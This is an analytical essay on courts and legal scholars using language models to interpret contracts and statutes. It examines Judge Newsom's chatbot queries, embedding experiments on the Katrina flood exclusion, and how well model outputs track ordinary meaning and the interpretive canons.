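# Language models as interpreters of contracts and statutes, and how they handle the canons of interpretation

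## How courts read disputed words, and how a language model answers

Legal interpretation is deciding what a contract, an insurance policy or a law means, usually to apply it to particular facts. The words are usually clear, but when they aren't, a case can depend on a single noun, and judges have long looked beyond their own intuitions for help. Since 2023 some scholars and a few judges have tried using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the best-known instance, from 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law, according to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025).

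### Ordinary meaning and the evidence for it

Newsom was looking for the word's ordinary meaning. The ordinary meaning of a legal text is what ordinary speakers of the language would take it to mean. American courts give ordinary meaning great weight, partly because Supreme Court justices broadly follow textualism, the theory that judges should apply enacted words as a reasonable reader would understand them.

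*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 language models on a case that shows how hard disputed words can be to interpret. Belinda's home insurance covers damage from water that escapes suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source", and gives burst pipes and broken appliances as examples. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint runs through the floor and down the walls. Does the policy cover the damage?

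A judge might start with a dictionary, which lists a word's possible senses but doesn't show which one fits a given sentence. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), Justice Thomas rejected one dictionary definition because the surrounding words inform a word's meaning, then relied on other dictionary definitions later in the same opinion. A judge might also use a corpus, a searchable database of real writing or speech. Justice Thomas Lee of the Utah Supreme Court used one in 2011 to study the word "custody" in a federal statute. A corpus shows which uses are common, but a rare use can still fall within a word's meaning, and a corpus is likely to have few examples of unusual things such as a bathtub full of paint.

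Surveys address the question more directly. At oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the most useful method. Belinda's case is one of 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier study. Researchers questioned more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States and collected about 30 answers to each scenario. Respondents could choose yes, no or "can't decide", and only 17% said the policy covered Belinda.

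### What the words mean and what follows in law

That 17% is a fact about readers, and a court still has to decide who pays for the walls. Another clause in the policy may deal with paint, or a statute may require insurers to cover such accidents. Lawyers sometimes use "interpretation" for finding what the words mean and "construction" for deciding what legal effect to give them, though in practice judges often don't separate the two.

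The rule "No vehicles in the park", a standard example in legal philosophy, shows how the steps can lead to different results. In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) imagine a guard who stops a boy named Tom at the gate with his small bicycle. The guard argues from ordinary language that a bicycle is a vehicle because a vehicle is anything that carries people. Tom's side argues from the purpose of the rule, since letting small children ride helps families enjoy the park and disturbs nobody. If the purpose carries more weight, Tom gets in without having to show that English speakers use "vehicle" differently from the guard.

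Much also depends on whether a text is ambiguous, meaning that it can reasonably be read in more than one way. Janeček and Sartor borrow an example from earlier research: "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply." This could mean that applicants need both degrees or that either one is enough. The test is whether a reading is reasonable, so a text may be ambiguous even if most people reject one of its readings.

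### Linguistic canons and protective canons

Courts have developed general rules, called canons, for choosing between possible readings. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the United States Congress, describes linguistic canons as presumptions about how people ordinarily use language. One of them is *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), under which a general word at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. If a sign bans "cars, motorcycles, vans and other vehicles", the canon supports reading "other vehicles" as motor vehicles, which would exclude bicycles. Under the last-antecedent rule, a qualifying phrase that follows several items applies only to the nearest one. "A discount for students and pensioners who live in the city" would then require pensioners, but not students, to live in the city.

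Claims of this sort are about readers, so anyone can test them. Justice Barrett has written that the textualist reason for relying on the canons weakens if they do not track common usage. Waldon and colleagues report that experiments support *ejusdem generis* fairly well. The evidence for some other canons is more doubtful.

A protective canon, by contrast, resolves doubt in favour of a weaker or affected party, whatever most readers think the text means. Three such canons recur in the research on language models.

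Under *contra proferentem*, a court reads an ambiguous contract term against the party who drafted it. According to the American Law Institute's summary of *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the doctrine applies only after a court has failed to determine what the parties intended.

Under the rule of lenity, a court should read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the defendant, so the state bears the consequences of unclear drafting.

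Under a clear-statement rule, a court will not read a law as having certain serious effects, such as removing a right, unless the law plainly provides for them. Examples in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* include applying a law retroactively and removing states' immunity from suit in federal court.

American lawyers class the two statutory rules as "substantive canons", a category that also includes rules not meant to protect a weaker party, such as the presumption that domestic laws do not apply abroad. *Reconsidering Substantive Canons*, a study of 296 Supreme Court cases, lists the usual criticisms of these canons, which are that judges made them up, that they defeat what Congress intended, and that they make outcomes hard to predict. The study finds much of the conventional wisdom about the canons overstated. In *Rudisill v. McDonough* (2024), Justice Kavanaugh,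 joined by Justice Barrett, argued against a canon that resolves doubts about benefit laws in favour of veterans, saying that courts should construe such laws as written.

That objection depends on the distinction between linguistic canons, which predict how readers understand a text, and protective canons, which allocate the loss when readers could reasonably differ. Suppose that 100 careful readers of another insurance clause split 60 to 40 in the insurer's favour, that both readings are reasonable, and that nothing else reveals what the parties intended. A court that follows the majority finds for the insurer, but a court that applies *contra proferentem* finds for the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the clause and could have written it better. More precise polling could help show that the clause was ambiguous, but it would not change the second result. The distinction therefore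 matters for language models too, since a model that predicted readers perfectly but reported only the majority view would still give the wrong answer in such a case.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. After "For a long time I went to bed", to use Waldon and colleagues' example, a well-tuned model gives "early" or "late" a high probability and "crackers" a low one. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Repeating these steps produces a full answer, such as a paragraph about the meaning of "landscaping".

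The software may always pick the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. With sampling, the same question can produce different answers on different tries.

The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of examples of text, and a training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A model with only this training is good at continuing documents but poor at answering requests. Waldon and colleagues prompted one such model, OpenAI's older davinci-002, for a haiku about a university football team. It produced a line offering a free pass to the next game for "winning contributions",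 as though the request had come from a competition notice. Instruction tuning addresses this problem by training the model further on pairs of requests and suitable responses. Developers usually add preference alignment, training the model on ratings so that its responses resemble the ones that raters liked.

These later stages can affect answers about language because some of the training examples are judgments about words. In a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Waldon and colleagues found an answer listing "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". Raters had given it 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness. The example illustrates how something other than ordinary usage can get into a model's answers, though one bad entry proves little about any commercial chatbot.

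The model answers from a prompt. The prompt contains the user's question, any earlier exchanges in the conversation and, in most chatbots, a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. Many recent models also write out their working first, then compute the final answer from both the prompt and that working. A change to any of this text can change the probabilities.

Newsom asks a model what a word means or whether it covers the facts of a case, a method Waldon and colleagues call a direct query. They doubt that the reply is a report on everything the model has processed, and cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy. Models generally gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence ("Every child has studied") than to an ungrammatical version ("Every child have studied"), but when the researchers asked whether a sentence was good English, the answer could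 contradict those probabilities. A model may therefore use a word as people commonly do and still describe that usage wrongly. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking about the park rule. The reply covered several possible purposes and concluded that the ban often includes bicycles, though not always. They found the reply useful, but point out that there is no precise ground truth for judging whether it is correct.

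### Why 0.7 for "yes" is not 70% of people

Suppose a researcher asks a model a yes-or-no question about a coverage dispute, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. The 0.7 describes the output of one system: if the researcher runs the same prompt 1,000 times, sampling at a temperature of 1, about 700 of the answers will begin with "yes". Real figures are messier. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) explains that researchers have to add up variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and that some probability goes to tokens that begin a refusal.

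The share of "yes" answers also depends on the temperature setting, which can change the share even when readers' understanding of the policy stays the same. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.5 that means squaring, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and the share of "yes" answers rises to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. At a temperature of 2 the software takes square roots instead, and the share falls to 60%. At zero it always picks the more likely token, so every answer is "yes".

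For a model with pretraining only, 1 is arguably the natural setting, because pretraining fits the probabilities to real text at that temperature. A probability of 0.7 should then mean that roughly 70% of similar passages continue with "yes". But passages on the internet are not a poll of policyholders, and instruction tuning and preference alignment then move the probabilities away from the frequencies in the text.

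Purushothama and colleagues measured how far model probabilities diverge from human answers on the 138 insurance scenarios. For each model, they subtracted the probability of "not covered" from the probability of "covered" and fitted a straight line between the difference and the share of people who answered "covered". Their reported slopes and cut-off points imply that a split of 0.7 to 0.3 in favor of "covered" corresponds to about 67% of people for GPT-4, and about 94% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. GPT-4 matches people closely at 0.7 but not at the extremes. When it gives "covered" a probability of 1, the line predicts that just over 80% of people will answer "covered", and when it gives "not covered" a probability of 1, about 30% still will.

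Even those conversions hold only on average. GPT-4 had the best fit of the 15 models, and its line accounted for 60% of the variation in human answers. The line fit some cases badly, including Belinda's paint. GPT-4's lead for "covered" was 0.85, so its probability for that answer was between 0.85 and 0.925, but only 17% of people agreed. GPT-4 is an old model, and the other 14 had little or no training beyond the instruction stage, so newer systems may well do better. Even so, a token probability is the chance of generating a word, and nobody should assume that it measures confidence or consensus.

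The same problem appears outside law. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave a model the odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability of the token for heads should have matched the odds in the prompt, but it was far off. They also compared models with surveys of opinions and reading tastes, using a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. GPT-4's token probabilities scored 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from assuming an equal split among the answers. When they had GPT-4 write out percentages as text instead, the distance fell to 0.229.

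Asking a model for percentages therefore looks like the better substitute for a poll, but the stated percentages can conflict with the model's token probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. When three models were prompted to predict a particular group's views, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on an average of 37% of questions. In a wider test of six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two disagreed about 28% of the time. These were questions of opinion, and the results may differ for disputes over the meaning of a word. But a judge who asked one model for a yes or no, and then for the percentage of people who would say yes, could get answers that favour opposite parties.

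## Judge Newsom's queries about "landscaping" and "physically restrained"

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and his clerks typed short questions into chatbots and read the prose answers. They didn't ask for probabilities or percentages. Newsom described the results in two 2024 concurrences, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* and *United States v. Deleon*. In a concurrence, a judge agrees with the outcome and adds separate remarks, and the chatbots' answers did not decide either case. Newsom printed his questions and the replies, so anyone can check his interpretation of them.

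### The trampoline and the insurance policy

James Snell ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama. Judge Branch (2024) sets out the facts for the court in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. The Weston family hired Snell to replace an above-ground trampoline with one at ground level. He dug a pit, put in drains, built retaining walls out of concrete blocks, added a decorative wooden cap and lowered the assembled trampoline into the hole. The job also included planting shrubs and laying sod. A few years later, a girl fell off the trampoline and struck her face on the wooden board around it. Her father sued the Westons, then added Snell as a defendant, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him.

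The policy covered injuries only if they arose from a listed operation, and the only one listed was "Insured performs landscaping." The policy did not define "landscaping," and the trial court held that the word's everyday meaning did not include installing a trampoline.

The appeals court did not decide that question. Snell had ticked "No" on his insurance application when asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so his answer decided the case. Branch wrote that Snell would lose even if the court found "landscaping" ambiguous and construed it in his favour.

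Newsom did not see that way of resolving the case at first, and he spent hours on the word "landscaping." He describes the search in his concurrence (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). One dictionary tied landscaping to plant cover, which would exclude walkways and accent lights. Another tied it to improving an area's appearance, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water away from the house. Newsom had once done that and thought he was landscaping. Photographs of Snell's work did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and didn't want to decide on instinct.

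"On a lark", Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The reply defined it as altering the visible features of an area of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", with planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. This was close to Newsom's own impression, but he was wary of accepting it for that reason alone, so he followed up with "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered that yes, this "can be considered a part of landscaping" because it changes the look and function of the space.

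Newsom put the same questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard gave a longer definition that included retaining walls as an example. Its answer about the trampoline was that everything depends on how one defines "landscaping". Newsom concluded that Snell's work, including the pit, the wall and the wooden cap, "just might be landscaping".

That conclusion goes beyond what Newsom asked. He didn't mention the retaining wall or the cap, where the girl was hurt, in either question. He also didn't quote the policy, which required Snell to show that the injury arose from landscaping, or the application, in which Snell had disclaimed this kind of work.

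### The argument from training data

Newsom's main reason for consulting a model is that its training data are an enormous sample of how people talk, which is what ordinary meaning depends on. He cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words, from sources ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He argues that a model that has learned which words go together in this text should be able to predict how people use "landscaping", since the word appears in advertisements, news stories, government records and do-it-yourself sites. He thinks it "scarcely debatable" that the data are at least relevant.

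Newsom also argues that models take account of context, so they can tell the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands. He adds that they cost little or nothing and that ordinary citizens can use them. Judges seldom explain why they prefer one dictionary definition to another, he says, but they can publish the question they put to a chatbot and the answer it gave. He calls surveys "wildly impractical" for courts, and he notes the criticism that people who compile a corpus have too much discretion over what goes into it.

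The training data may well be relevant, but a judge sees only the model's reply, which is also shaped by instruction tuning and preference alignment. Waldon and colleagues doubt that the reply to a direct query provides any information about the data. Newsom concedes that it is nearly impossible to tell which training data a model draws on for a given answer.

Snell's brief in *Snell* had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT defined it as "the process of altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's definition differed from ChatGPT's by one verb. The resemblance doesn't prove that either model was repeating Wikipedia, but training data contain definitions as well as everyday uses, and asking for a definition makes a model more likely to reproduce one. If the models were repeating Wikipedia,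 Newsom got a definition that one of the parties had already cited rather than a summary of how millions of people talk, and it looked like independent agreement because two chatbots produced it.

Newsom acknowledges that models "hallucinate", or make up facts, though he expects this to matter less for a general question about meaning than for a question with one specific answer. Models also miss speech that never reaches the internet, which may leave out poorer and rural people. He calls this a serious concern, but points out that dictionary editors rely on written sources too. He gives the example of "toboggan", which ChatGPT defined only as a sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap.

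Newsom worried less about manipulation. A lawyer or judge might try several models or reword the question until they get the answer they want, but people already shop among dictionaries, and he thinks full disclosure of the research keeps this in check. That works only if the disclosure is complete, because readers can rerun a published question but have no way of finding one that the judge left out. He also considered whether litigants, including AI companies, might plant text in the training data, but given the amount of data, he found it "almost inconceivable" that anyone could shift the result this way unnoticed.

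Newsom ends by advising anyone who repeats the exercise to try several wordings and models, report the range of answers, and gauge the model's confidence by asking it or by repeating the question. He would also like engineers to let users limit a query to a particular period, because courts give words the meaning they had when the text was adopted. This made little difference for Snell's policy, which dated from 2017, but it would matter for a law from 1868.

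### The gun and the cashier

Just over three months later, the same court decided a robber's appeal in *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the main opinion. Deleon had walked into a convenience store, asked for cigarettes and handed over $10. When the cashier opened the register, Deleon pointed a handgun at him across the counter. The cashier gave him the cash and, when that ran out, $40 worth of stamps. The robbery lasted about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier.

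Federal sentencing guidelines assign each offence a level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. For robbery, the guidelines add two levels if someone was "physically restrained" to help the robber commit the crime or escape. The trial judge applied this enhancement, which took Deleon from level 20 to 22. Earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions had held that a robber physically restrains people by leaving them no alternative but to comply. A three-judge panel cannot overrule such precedents, so the panel upheld the enhancement.

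All three judges thought the precedents were wrong. In a concurrence that Judge Abudu joined, Rosenbaum argued that a physical restraint must act on the body, since otherwise "physically" would add nothing to "restrained". She had looked up the two words separately and combined the definitions. Newsom agreed with her reading, but noted that this method fails for phrases like "white noise", and that no reputable dictionary he knew of defines "physically restrained" as a unit. He thought a language model might help, because it deals with phrases in context.

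Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?", and then asked Claude the same question. When he asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, which unsettled him because a printed dictionary's definitions don't change within a few seconds. On August 9, 2024, he ran what he called a mini-experiment, asking the question ten times each of the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a new chat every time.

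The 30 replies varied in length and in their examples. By Newsom's account, every reply from ChatGPT and Claude used "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers". Gemini's replies didn't always, but they gave examples such as holding, tying and locking. He saw a common core in the replies, that physical restraint requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or some device. A clerk also ran the question in a paid OpenAI tool with the temperature at zero, and that reply added a contrast between physical measures and "verbal commands or psychological tactics".

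Newsom's appendix prints all 30 replies, and they support him only in part. Four of Claude's ten replies list blocking a person's path as an example, which requires neither touch nor a device. All ten of Claude's replies mention confining someone to a space. Their examples are mostly rooms and cells, but a prosecutor could still quote that wording, because the trial judge had found that the gun restrained the cashier to "the space where he was standing". None of the 30 replies mentions a gun or a threat, so a judge still has to work out whether a cashier at gunpoint is physically restrained.

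Newsom came to see the variation as a point in the models' favour. He explains that developers set chatbots to vary their output, and that people on the street, asked the same question, would also give answers that differed in detail but shared a common core. The comparison is weak, because the temperature setting alone can widen or narrow the spread of a chatbot's answers. The experiment shows that three systems give stable definitions, but not how many speakers would accept them.

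### How the claim narrowed

In *Snell*, Newsom already regretted the trampoline question. He wrote that models are best used like dictionaries, to find out how people generally use a word, not to apply it to the facts of a case. In *Deleon* he asked only for the definition. He also saw a particular use for the models in explaining phrases that dictionaries don't define, and gave them a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside the traditional tools. He added that nobody should expect AI to bring "scientific certainty" to interpretation. His confidence in the models grew within these limits, "perhaps more so with each interaction".

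Asking for a definition is safer because it leaves the dispute out, but it also gives the judge less help in resolving it. Deleon's appeal was about whether fear of a gun counts as physical restraint, and most of the definitions don't cover that.

### *Contra proferentem* and lenity in the two cases

According to Branch's summary of his arguments about coverage, Snell said that the trial court had mistaken the plain meaning of "landscaping", read "arises from" too narrowly and taken too narrow a view of the lawsuit against him. The summary does not include *contra proferentem*. The rule was available in principle, because the insurer had issued a policy with an undefined word and the policyholder disputed its meaning. The court even assumed, for the sake of argument, the result that the rule would have produced. Snell still lost, because his "No" on the application left no doubt about recreational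 equipment for the rule to resolve.

Newsom's questions could not have triggered the rule because they mentioned no contract, drafter or policyholder. The trampoline question he regretted came closest. ChatGPT's "can be considered" and Bard's "depends" together suggest that the word has more than one reasonable reading, as the rule requires. To test for that properly, he would have had to give the models the whole policy, including the application, and ask whether each side's reading was reasonable.

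None of the opinions in *Deleon* mentions the rule of lenity. Rosenbaum considered the guideline clear in Deleon's favour, so she would not have needed lenity, and the precedents bound the panel in any case. But federal judges have disagreed about these words for years. By her count, at least five other appeals courts read the enhancement narrowly, four read it broadly, and another weighs five factors. A defence lawyer arguing for lenity would start with that split, though a split doesn't by itself make a text ambiguous. None of Newsom's 30 replies reflects the disagreement. Repeating a question to find what the answers have in common filters out the less common reading, which may be the one a defendant needs if lenity applies to the guidelines.

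### A dog in a hot car

In February 2025 the highest local court in Washington, D.C. brought ChatGPT into a dispute about proof. Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025) each wrote an opinion in *Ross v. United States*, the case of Niya Ross, who had left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car. It was 98 degrees Fahrenheit that day and the dog was in the car for over an hour, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the case. The trial court convicted Ross of animal cruelty, but the appeals court reversed because prosecutors had offered no specific proof of the temperature inside the car or of heat-related distress in the dog. Shanker, writing for the court, said the government must prove a crime "with evidence, not with appeals to common knowledge".

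Deahl dissented. He asked ChatGPT whether it could say, beyond a reasonable doubt, that an hour and 20 minutes in such heat would raise "a plain and strong likelihood of harming the dog". ChatGPT answered "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt" and gave a long explanation. According to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025), he also pointed out that ChatGPT could distinguish a hot car from a cold day outdoors, and argued that a fact finder could use similar common sense.

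The majority also posed a query, based on an earlier case, *Long*, about whether a car was worth more than $1,000. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, the reply was that the car was probably worth that much, but that whether its value had been proved beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors. Howard, concurring, traced both queries to Newsom's example and discussed the ethical and practical questions judges face in using such tools.

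Newsom asked what words mean, while Deahl used ChatGPT to gauge what everybody knows about hot cars, and his question included both the facts of the case and the legal standard. The two replies don't contradict each other, since they concern different facts, but each suited the opinion that quoted it. Deahl's result may show that the danger is common knowledge, but it can't supply the missing evidence about the inside of Ross's car. A model that repeats "beyond a reasonable doubt" from the question also has not necessarily applied that standard.

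### A comparison with eight court decisions

Most protective canons apply only to ambiguous texts, so it matters whether a model and a court agree about which texts are ambiguous. *Beyond Words* (Scher 2025), by a law student at the University of Southern California, tested this on eight decisions from January 2023 to January 2025 in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled expressly on ambiguity. Scher used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 100 paraphrases of a yes-or-no question about each text, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer each paraphrase with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". He averaged the model's five most probable numbers for each prompt, weighted by probability, so that the temperature setting would not affect the results. He treated scores near either end as a finding that the text was clear, and scores in the middle as a finding of ambiguity.

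The model's finding differed from the court's in four of the eight cases. (One passage in the article counts five matches, but the table shows four.) In *M&T Farms*, the question was whether a partnership that sold its partners' crops was engaged in "farming activity" under a federal crop insurance policy. The court found the term ambiguous, while GPT-4 Turbo averaged 98.47 for yes. In *Leuthauser*, the court held that airport screeners are plainly officers with power to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests", because screening is a search. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 31.71, with answers bunched near 0, 50 and 100. Scher suspects that it took the phrase to mean an officer must have all three powers.

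Eight cases are too few to establish a rate of disagreement. Even if they were a random sample, four disagreements out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. The model also had less information than the judges. For an extradition treaty with Peru, the prompt was a question about whether "charged with" includes non-formal charges, whereas the court could compare the phrase with the rest of the treaty and with similar treaties. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a newer one might do better with the full text.

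The matches are less reassuring than they look. *Paulson* was about a tax on people who "receive", or "have on the date of the decedent's death", property from an estate. The court applied the last-antecedent rule and held that the date limits only "have". GPT-4 Turbo overwhelmingly applied the date to both verbs. This counts as agreement because the court and the model both treated the text as clear, though they read it in opposite ways. In *Buero*, a dispute over pay for time spent in security lines, the model's average of 66 matched the court's finding of ambiguity. But that average combined confident yeses to some paraphrases of the question with confident noes to others. Larger experiments on reworded questions have examined this problem.

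### The *ex parte* objection

Scher also argues that a judge who relies on a chatbot may be engaging in improper *ex parte* communication, which is contact about a pending case between a judge and someone else while one or more parties are absent. Judicial ethics rules restrict it, chiefly because the absent party cannot respond to what the judge has heard.

The best reply is that a judge may look up "landscaping" in a dictionary without telling anyone, and that a chatbot is also a reference work with no stake in the case. This is a fair defence of Newsom's request for a definition, but it is weaker when the judge describes the dispute to the chatbot. Editors wrote the dictionary entry before the case began, and it is the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot generates its reply from the judge's own account of the facts. Deahl's question about the dog described the dispute in this way,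 and Newsom's question about the trampoline did so to a lesser degree.

Newsom prints everything in the opinion, which lets critics check the work, but the parties see it too late to respond before the decision. A judge could answer most of this objection by sending the parties the proposed question and all the replies before deciding, and inviting comments. In *Snell*, the insurer could then have pointed out that the question left out the application, where Snell had ticked "No".

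## The Hurricane Katrina flood exclusion and other contract cases reread by models

In both concurrences, Newsom cited *Generative Interpretation* (2024), by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors at the universities of Alabama and Pennsylvania. They use the term to mean applying a language model to a contract, and to evidence about it, to predict what the parties would have said they meant when they signed. Arbel and Hoffman went back to well-known contract cases, tracked down several of the original contracts and asked models about the disputed terms. They claim that the answers are sensible, cheap and fairly easy to reproduce, which makes the method "good enough" for many cases. They don't claim to have proved the answers correct, since nobody can go back and ask the parties.

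### The levees and the word "flood"

When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, the levees broke and water filled much of the city. Many property policies excluded damage from "flood, surface water, waves, tides, tidal waves, overflow of any body of water", whether or not wind drove the water. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, policyholders argued that "flood" might not include water let in by human error, and they blamed the Army Corps of Engineers for the levee failures. The insurers replied that the word covers rising water whatever the cause.

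A federal trial court found the word "flood" ambiguous in 2006. The next year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, held that it plainly means any inundation, regardless of cause. The court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises, many earlier cases and two linguistic canons. It also reasoned that distinguishing natural from other causes would leave flood exclusions with little effect wherever there was a levee. A Louisiana appeals court then found the word ambiguous in a separate case, but the state's supreme court reversed it in 2008. Critics accused the Fifth Circuit of misusing its dictionaries and canons to reach a result that suited business.

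For Arbel and Hoffman, the case shows how much effort textualism can take without convincing anyone who doubted the result. They wanted to know whether the widely shared meaning of "flood" reasonably excludes disasters that people cause. (Whether to read a doubtful exclusion against the insurer who wrote it is a separate question.)

### Measuring distance from the exclusion

They did not put this question to a chatbot. They used ten embedding models from the top of a public leaderboard. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, and models tend to give similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. One can treat each list as an arrow and compare the directions of two arrows, *a* and *b*. The usual measure, cosine distance, is

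1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point in nearly the same direction, the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 1. Real embeddings have far more entries, but the calculation is the same.

Arbel and Hoffman embedded the exclusion clause and phrases for possible sources of damage, some natural and some human. They added "tears of joy" and "police" as quality checks, because neither has much to do with floods. For each model, they rescaled the distances from the clause so that the nearest phrase scored 0 and the farthest scored 1, then averaged the scores across models. Natural and human causes were mixed together in the ranking, and both checks were farther from the clause than heavy rainfall or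 a severe storm. Arbel and Hoffman called this "objective, cheap support" for the Fifth Circuit's view that floods can have unnatural causes, and said it also counts against Louisiana rulings that water from a broken main is not a flood.

The result is a chart of relative distances, with no estimate of how many people would call a levee breach a flood. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a judge must still decide how close is close enough. Embedding distance also measures only how related two texts are, and they can be related in many ways. A fire is not a flood, but fire came out closer to the exclusion than tears of joy did. Arbel and Hoffman suggest this may be because people also insure against fire. A phrase about a broken levee may likewise be close to the clause because both are about water, whether or not readers think the clause covers it.

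The quality checks also changed between versions. In their July draft, Arbel and Hoffman (2023) measured distances from a different clause and used floods caused by "joy" and by "deforestation" as the checks. Both were farther from the clause than floods caused by rain or a storm, which they counted as a pass. But deforestation can make floods worse, and people are responsible for it, so its distance was some evidence against their conclusion that the models don't distinguish between human and natural causes.

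In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), three other legal scholars, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, reran the published experiment. The rerun cost about $50 and took a few hours, which supports the claim that the method is cheap. They kept the ten models, the phrases and cosine distance, but varied two easily missed choices in the code.

One was the point from which to measure direction. Two embeddings can point the same way from a neutral point but in different directions from the exclusion clause. The other was the rescaling. Suppose a model puts rain at a distance of 0.20, a storm at 0.25, a levee breach at 0.30 and "tears of joy" at 0.70. Rescaled, the first three become 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the levee breach looks much like the natural causes. Without "tears of joy", they become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the levee breach looks remote. The phrase was meant to check the result, but it also affects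 the result because it sets the top of the scale.

With both original choices, natural and human causes were interleaved, as Arbel and Hoffman had reported. A simpler rescaling alone weakened the result, and a different viewpoint alone made the quality check fail. With both changes, natural and human causes separated and the result flipped. (The charts' caption swaps which sides the first and last support, but the text is clear.) Arbel and Hoffman could fairly discard the version that fails the quality check, but they give no rule for preferring their own version to the one with both changes.

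The chart is weak evidence for either side until someone sets these choices in advance, for reasons unrelated to the case. Better models wouldn't solve this problem, because the same ten models produced all four charts. None of this shows that the Fifth Circuit was wrong.

### How ambiguous was the loan agreement?

Arbel and Hoffman used *Trident Center v. Connecticut General Life Insurance*, a 1988 case, to show how models might quantify ambiguity. A group of lawyers and investors had borrowed $56 million at 12.25% interest for an office building. When interest rates fell, they wanted to repay early and refinance. The promissory note said that for the first 12 years they "shall not have the right to prepay". Another clause set a 10% prepayment fee if they defaulted and the lender called in the loan, and the borrowers argued that this clause allowed them to repay early.

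California courts allow evidence from outside a contract, such as testimony about the negotiations, if the text is "reasonably susceptible" to the reading the evidence supports. Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit thought the text clearly ruled out early repayment, but he sent the case back for such evidence, complaining that under California law no contract was clear enough to keep it out. Arbel and Hoffman point out that if he really was sure, he could have refused the evidence under the "reasonably susceptible" test.

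Arbel and Hoffman obtained the original note and gave it to GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Meta's Llama-2. According to the code, which Grimmelmann and colleagues examined, the prompt asked each model to rate, from 0 (wrong) to 100 (correct), the statement that the note's wording is "REASONABLY susceptible" to a reading that lets the borrower repay early. Arbel and Hoffman asked each model 100 times at a temperature of 1 so that the answers would vary. The average rating was about 41, and Llama-2 rated the borrowers' reading higher than the other two did. They took this to mean that the models roughly agreed that the note did not allow early repayment, and that on the dominant reading the note was not ambiguous. They acknowledged that some answers favoured the borrowers.

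But the prompt asked whether the borrowers' reading was reasonable, and a reading can be reasonable without being the most likely one. A score of 41 on that question suggests that the models were undecided, which would be a reason to let the evidence in. The article blurs this distinction by saying that the models estimated how likely it was that the parties intended to allow early repayment. Most protective canons depend on whether a reading is reasonable, and Arbel and Hoffman concede that the method cannot determine what score makes it so.

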